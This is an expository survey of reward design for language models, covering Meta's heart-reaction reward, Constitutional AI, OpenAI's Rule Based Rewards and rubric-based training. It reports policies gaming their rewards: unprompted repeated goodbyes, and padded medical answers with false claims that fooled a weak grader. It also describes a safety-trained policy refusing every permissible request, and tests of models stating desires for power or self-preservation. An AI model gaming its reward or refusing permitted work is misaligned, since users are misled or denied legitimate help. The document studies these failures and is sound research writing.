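A policy raises its total reward by improving whichever dimension is easiest to improve, which may not be the one the developer cares about most. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, observed this at Meta when they added a reward for users' positive reactions alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

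Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction, to a response, but do so for only about 0.1% of messages. Researchers trained a reward model to predict which responses would receive one, using a million examples in which they had raised the share of hearts to 10%. Users get no labeling instructions for the heart, as with the thumbs-up buttons in ChatGPT.

The researchers chose this signal partly because new users who gave more Love Reactions on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to earn Love Reactions, the average predicted score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love Reactions from real users.

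They then trained three policies from the same 70-billion-parameter model. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so no response received all three scores. The weights controlled how much each task counted in training. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 for all three policies, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers tested each policy with the public on at least a million prompts.

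| Weight on hearts | Love Reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger weight produced more hearts, but helpfulness fell four times as much as it did under the smaller weight. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts under both weights. Han and colleagues write in their summary that the model achieved the 28% gain while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with these results. However, the size of the helpfulness loss is hard to judge because the helpfulness reward model was trained on comparisons and its scores have no natural zero.

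The gain in hearts is large in relative terms but amounts to only about 28 extra reactions per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, even though one user may send many.

The policies received the extra hearts mostly because their tone changed. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both new policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. With the weight at 0.3, the policy sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had shown no sign of leaving.

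The training data explain the goodbyes. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned that association correctly, but the policy could produce a farewell at any point in a conversation. Writing "bye" is much easier than giving better advice, so a policy trained to earn hearts will tend to do it first.

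Han and colleagues guarded against the best-known shortcut, response length, by making sure that predicted hearts depended little on it. Average response length changed by no more than 2%, but the policy learned a different shortcut that they had not removed. Their reward model also gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract these low scores.

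The researchers dealt with the problem by trying several weights and looking at the results. They preferred 0.1, which brought a modest gain without repetitive goodbyes, although "bye" still appeared almost three times as often as in the baseline. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, since the helpfulness reward model should give a farewell a high score when a user is leaving and a low one in the middle of a conversation. They have not tested this idea, and it would require a cutoff that means the same thing on every prompt, which a reward model trained only on comparisons doesn't provide.

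## Written rules, rubrics and AI labelers

No formula for combining scores can make up for vague labeling instructions. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) explains that a model can misbehave when developers give labelers vague instructions for the comparisons used to train the reward model. The model may give advice on committing crimes, or it may refuse innocent requests and hedge too much. An early version of GPT-4 listed general steps for making a bomb. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version refused to answer and warned about smoking. Telling labelers to be more cautious might have prevented the first mistake but would have encouraged the second.

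*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which labelers ranked responses to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some labelers favored responses that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues give this as an example of labelers relying on their own biases when instructions are vague. A reward model trained on such rankings could favor the US number wherever the user lives, and correcting the mistake often means paying for new labels.

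The obvious remedy is more detailed instructions. Since 2022, developers have also had labelers check one rule at a time and, later, had language models do the judging.

### Labelers who judge one rule

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot for finding information. The researchers divided the requirements for good dialogue into rules in ordinary language and asked labelers about each rule separately. A labeler could therefore decide whether Sparrow had broken one rule without weighing that rule against everything else.

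The researchers trained one reward model on preferences and a second to detect rule violations. Unlike a standard reward model, the second received the rule as part of its input, which specified the question the labeler had answered. When people tried to make the trained chatbot break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

This approach takes a lot of human work. Mu and colleagues report that people labeled more than 14,000 conversations for Sparrow. A developer that changes a rule may have to collect some of those labels again.

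### AI labelers with a constitution

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace human labels on harmlessness with judgments from a language model, which follows a short list of written principles called a constitution. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes one aim of the method, which was to give language models "explicit values determined by a constitution" rather than values determined implicitly by large-scale human feedback. People can read the principles directly instead of having to infer a standard from thousands of comparisons.

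In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain how a principle becomes a reward during reinforcement learning, which follows a supervised stage of training. They give an AI labeler a question, two responses and one principle, formatted as a multiple-choice test. They then train a reward model to match the probability that the labeler assigns to each response.

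A single human label sets the share p in the log-odds rule to 0 or 1, but an AI labeler can give a value in between. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the first response being better, the reward gap for that pair should approach ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39. The wording of the principle can therefore affect the size of the gap as well as its direction. However, this probability reflects one language model's confidence, not how a group of people would divide.

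Kundu and colleagues wrote four versions of the principle for each behavior they wanted to discourage and picked one at random for each comparison. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that mixing principles made the reward model more robust than using a single one. In 2023, Lee and colleagues applied AI feedback to tasks other than safety, in work they called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback).

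A vague instruction stays vague when an AI labeler applies it. Mu and colleagues point out that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the language model to determine what counts as harm. The developer has replaced a human labeler's discretion with the model's, which costs less and is easier to repeat.

### How Rule Based Rewards work

OpenAI had already used a more specific kind of AI feedback for GPT-4. A GPT-4 classifier used a written rubric to sort each response into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a response with disallowed content, or a safe answer. The policy earned extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI had changed much else between the two models.

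Mu and colleagues developed this into Rule Based Rewards. They start from a policy document that says which requests the model should refuse and how. Their test version covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It called for one of three responses to each kind of request:

- a hard refusal, with a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help;
- a soft refusal, which for self-harm acknowledges the user's emotional state but still declines to describe methods;
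- a full answer, including to requests that only resemble dangerous ones, such as classifying a hateful text.

The researchers then broke the policy down into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, that it states an inability to comply, that it criticizes the user's request or values, and that it provides at least part of what the user asked for. Rules specify which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable. For a request that the model should refuse, the ideal response states an inability to comply without being judgmental. For a permissible request, any refusal is unacceptable.

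A language model called the grader evaluates each proposition. Its prompt contains a description of the relevant policy, a few examples and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers use the probabilities of those two words to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. They divided the task into propositions because they had found that language models are more accurate when answering a narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when rating a response against a long policy.

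To write good grader prompts, the researchers labeled 518 responses by hand and revised the prompts until the grader's answers matched their labels well. The largest grader averaged 94% accuracy and the smallest 44%, so the method depends heavily on a capable model.

The grader's probabilities become a score that the researchers add to an ordinary reward:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

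Each φ is a probability from the grader, either for a single proposition or for a class such as "ideal", and each w is a weight. Each type of response has about 20 of these terms. The helpfulness reward comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, with no unsafe requests in the data.

The researchers fitted the weights on pairs of responses whose order followed from the rules, using what is called a hinge loss:

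loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse response − total reward of better response).

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and the helpfulness reward model gives 2.0 to instructions and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The refusal should rank higher, so without any rules the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. A rule then adds one proposition, that the response states an inability to comply, with a weight of 3. The grader gives this proposition a probability of 0.95 for the refusal and 0.05 for the instructions. The refusal's total becomes 0.5 + 2.85 = 3.35, and the instructions' total becomes 2.0 + 0.15 = 2.15. The refusal now leads by 1.2, which exceeds the required margin of 1, so the loss is zero.

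The Bradley–Terry loss would keep pushing these two scores apart, but the hinge loss stops once the better response leads by one point. The hinge loss therefore enforces an order and a minimum gap, and the gaps can't be interpreted as log-odds.

No labeler compared the responses used for fitting. For a request that the model should refuse, the researchers had a language model write one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the disallowed content. They built similar sets for about 6,700 prompts, although about 300 per category were enough. Fitting so few weights takes minutes on a laptop, and a developer that changes its policy can edit the rules and refit the weights.

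Mu and colleagues in effect turned labeling instructions into a reward function. OpenAI's instructions for human labelers contained similar rules, such as giving the top rating to a short apology with a statement of inability and the lowest to disallowed content. Those rules affect the policy only through the labelers' ratings and a trained reward model, whereas with Rule Based Rewards the grader applies the rules to every response the policy writes to a safety prompt during training.

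### Results against human safety labels

Mu and colleagues compared three policies that all learned from helpfulness comparisons. One also learned from human safety labels, and another was trained with Rule Based Rewards. Researchers on the team judged responses to 283 permissible requests and 70 that called for a hard refusal, without knowing which policy had written each response.

| Training | No disallowed content | Permissible requests not refused | F1 |
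|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

The last column combines the two rates a and b as 2 × a × b ÷ (a + b), which is closer to the lower rate. The policy trained with human safety labels produced no disallowed content in this test but refused about 15% of permissible requests. Rule Based Rewards removed more than half of the disallowed content while adding only about one percentage point of refusals.

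F1 makes the policy trained only for helpfulness look better than it is, because most of the test requests were harmless. On 790 prompts from real conversations that a classifier had flagged as unsafe, that policy produced disallowed content about 31% of the time, compared with 4% for the policy trained with Rule Based Rewards and 0.2% for the one trained with human safety labels. These figures are based on the same propositions that OpenAI used in training. Measured with Llama Guard, a separate detector from Meta, the rates were 14%, 5% and 1%, respectively.

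F1 also weights the two kinds of failure equally. A developer worried mainly about dangerous responses could reasonably choose the model trained on human labels, which was the safest in every test. The experiment shows that Rule Based Rewards gave a better balance under OpenAI's policy, but it doesn't show that a language model judges safety better than people do.

Rule Based Rewards needed much less human data. When the researchers cut the human safety labels to 518 responses, the number they had used to tune the grader, the resulting policy did slightly worse than the Rule Based Rewards policy on both safety and refusals. The comparison is rough because different people labeled the two sets.

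### Why the first policy refused everything

The policy in the table that was trained on human safety labels was OpenAI's second attempt. The first policy refused every permissible request in the evaluation set and had a perfect safety score as a result.

The labelers knew the policy and had worked on similar prompts for months. For each prompt, they collected four responses from a language model and rated them from 1 to 7 according to detailed guidelines. OpenAI also asked them to make the four responses diverse, but the initial instructions didn't specify how often the four responses to a permissible prompt should include a refusal.

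Only a third of the permissible prompts had such an example. Across the data, refusals that labelers had rated highly outnumbered those they had rated poorly by about three to one. If a reward model scored responses only by whether they were refusals, and refusals won three comparisons out of four, the log-odds rule would put refusals ln 3, or 1.10 points, ahead. A real reward model also takes the prompt into account and could learn that refusals are good for some prompts and bad for others, but it needs enough comparisons in which a refusal of a harmless request loses. OpenAI's first reward model scored such refusals almost as high as helpful answers.

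Safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, so a small set of labels can evidently have a large effect when it covers something the rest of the data doesn't. Those labels could all have been correct. The failure resembles the one in the driving game, where people followed the rule they had learned but judged too few pairs that could show the value of finishing early.

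To fix the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each permissible prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The 91.7 in the table comes from the policy trained on the corrected comparisons. That policy no longer refused everything, but it still refused too much.

Rule Based Rewards avoid this failure because whenever the policy refuses a permissible request, the grader detects it and the reward falls immediately. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels lowered a smaller policy's refusal rate on permissible requests by about 16 percentage points. But policies refused more often when the researchers set the weights by hand, used a smaller grader or trained on a larger share of harmful prompts.

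### One principle in place of many

Mu and colleagues wanted detailed rules because general ones leave so much to the model's judgment. Kundu and colleagues had earlier compared specific principles with a general one. They trained one reward model with principles aimed at five specific behaviors, including stating a desire for power or for self-preservation. They trained another with a constitution whose only principle was to do what is best for humanity.

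Both reward models then chose between a risky and a harmless answer to each of many test questions. One question asked whether the model would say it should shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. The reward model with the general constitution favored harmless answers nearly as reliably as the one with specific principles. It also detected ordinary harmful content better than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters in the main comparisons, generalized this well.

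Crowdworkers judged a policy trained with the general principle to be almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with principles against specific harms. But Kundu and colleagues found that detailed constitutions gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. They also considered it a significant drawback that the short constitution leaves important moral questions to a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

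These tests mostly measure statements about desires and values, which may not predict how a model acts when given a task. They also don't show whether each principle in a longer constitution has its intended effect. *C3AI* (February 2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, reported that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows a specific principle.

### Reward models that read the instruction

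In Constitutional AI, the reward model still learns from labels and is not given the principle. Some newer reward models take the written instruction as input. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduces one that follows principles stated in ordinary language. In theory, a developer could ask such a model to favor detail for one product and brevity for another without collecting any labels. The instruction would then affect the reward directly, but the effect would depend on how well the model understands the wording. The researchers left two problems for later work, the model's sensitivity to small changes in phrasing and the risk that someone could write a principle to manipulate the scores.

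The quality of the principles matters. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which language models used written principles to judge responses. Principles the models had written themselves barely improved their judgments over using none, while a filtered selection improved them significantly. This suggests that a written criterion can be useless if it adds nothing the model wouldn't have considered anyway.

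*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested how AI judges' scores changed when a rubric's criteria were put in reverse order or reworded without changing their meaning. Scores tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than with methods that first converted it into a fixed scoring procedure or adjusted the scores afterward. This difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reviews 2024 research with similar findings, including cases in which the order of the options changed the judge's preference.

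An AI judge can also stick to its verdict when its criterion is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations with responses from Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA. Another language model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, while the conversation and response stayed the same. The paper argues that a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of the Gemma responses and 32.2% of the LLaMA ones.

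Those figures may exaggerate the problem. A fairly small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criteria, and the researchers checked its work only qualitatively, by hand. A response can also fail both a criterion and its opposite. If the original criterion requires a correct dose and the new one requires an incorrect dose, a response that mentions no dose fails both, and the judge is right not to change its verdict. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain most of the failures. An AI labeler may often be judging whether a response seems good in general, much as participants in the driving game kept judging how well the van was driven when researchers asked a different question.

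### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics written for individual prompts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents training with these rubrics as a generalization of training on problems with checkable answers. A mathematics problem has a single criterion, whether the final answer is correct, while a medical question might have a dozen with different weights. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics used where answers can't be checked, and also alongside answer checks, for example to penalize faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

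A language model marks each criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

(weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ total weight.

A rubric for the broken microwave could give 5 points for warning about the capacitor, 3 for listing checks an amateur can do, and 4 for *not* explaining work on the high-voltage parts. If the full answer includes the warning and the checks, it earns 8 of the 12 points, or 0.67. The cautious answer earns all 12, and the refusal earns 4. If the rubric's writer forgets the last criterion, the full and cautious answers both get a perfect score, so the reward no longer favors the cautious one.

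Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, examined how a policy can exploit such a reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more advanced models checked the grader's work. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the policy's newly credited criteria all three checkers rejected.

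With the weak grader, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The policy's reward kept rising after its real quality stopped improving. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy lost a quarter of its earlier gain by the end of training. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

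The wording of the criteria contributed to these errors. Most often, in about a third of all cases, the graders gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. They also gave credit when the response only implied the required claim or made a different claim on the same subject. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the other, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones, as Mu and colleagues did with their propositions, might prevent some of these errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

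A better grader can't repair a rubric that leaves something out. The researchers had the three advanced models compare responses from before and after training with the strong grader on medical questions. With the rubric in front of them, the models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same models preferred the *untrained* one on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why:

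| Dimension | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was on criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was on criteria that require a response to be correct or to avoid something. The policy learned to write longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that the policy could satisfy a safety criterion by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor.

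This evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained only one policy in each setting. An automated system generated the rubrics, and HealthBench's physician-written rubrics were less one-sided, with 76% of the weight on content to include. But AI judges usually favor long responses, so their preference for the untrained policy's shorter ones is fairly convincing. The result also resembles OpenAI's summarizers, which learned to copy text as the easiest way to satisfy a sensible instruction.

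Researchers have started to look for remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge to observe when a policy begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a policy to adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead aims to repair defects in the rubric before training begins. Unlike dropout, repair could add a criterion that the writer forgot.

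### Detailed rules or general principles

Specific rules help when a developer collects labels. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the Sparrow paper, reports that asking labelers about each rule separately produced more targeted judgments and allowed more efficient reward models for the rules.

General principles can cover what a list leaves out, as overall verdicts from labelers can. A policy in training will try many responses the rubric's writer never imagined, and a capable model told to do what is best for humanity can at least judge them by that principle. General principles are also quick to write and don't need revision whenever users make a new kind of request.

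The weakness of broad principles is that the developer doesn't know in advance how the model will interpret them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of these methods, points out that a model interprets a phrase like "good for humanity" based on its training data, and so may favor the perspectives most common there. That bias could be hard to notice before release. An omission from a list of rules is easier to find and correct, because a developer can read the list and see that it doesn't mention, for example, hotlines outside the United States.

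Detailed rules work best where the developer has already decided what it wants and a grader can easily check it, as with how a model should refuse a request for malware. Essay quality meets neither condition, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be harder to apply there. They suggest using rules for points that are easy to state, such as avoiding slang, and human comparisons for qualities like coherence. Their reward for permissible requests already worked this way, with rules that penalized refusals and a reward model that scored helpfulness.

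*Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes that the developer write a general rubric, which a language model then turns into specific criteria for each pair of responses, based on how the two differ. The judge compares the responses on each criterion. Criteria that adapt to the responses could cover problems that a fixed list misses. But the developer doesn't write these criteria, so it would have to check whether the model interpreted the general rubric as intended.
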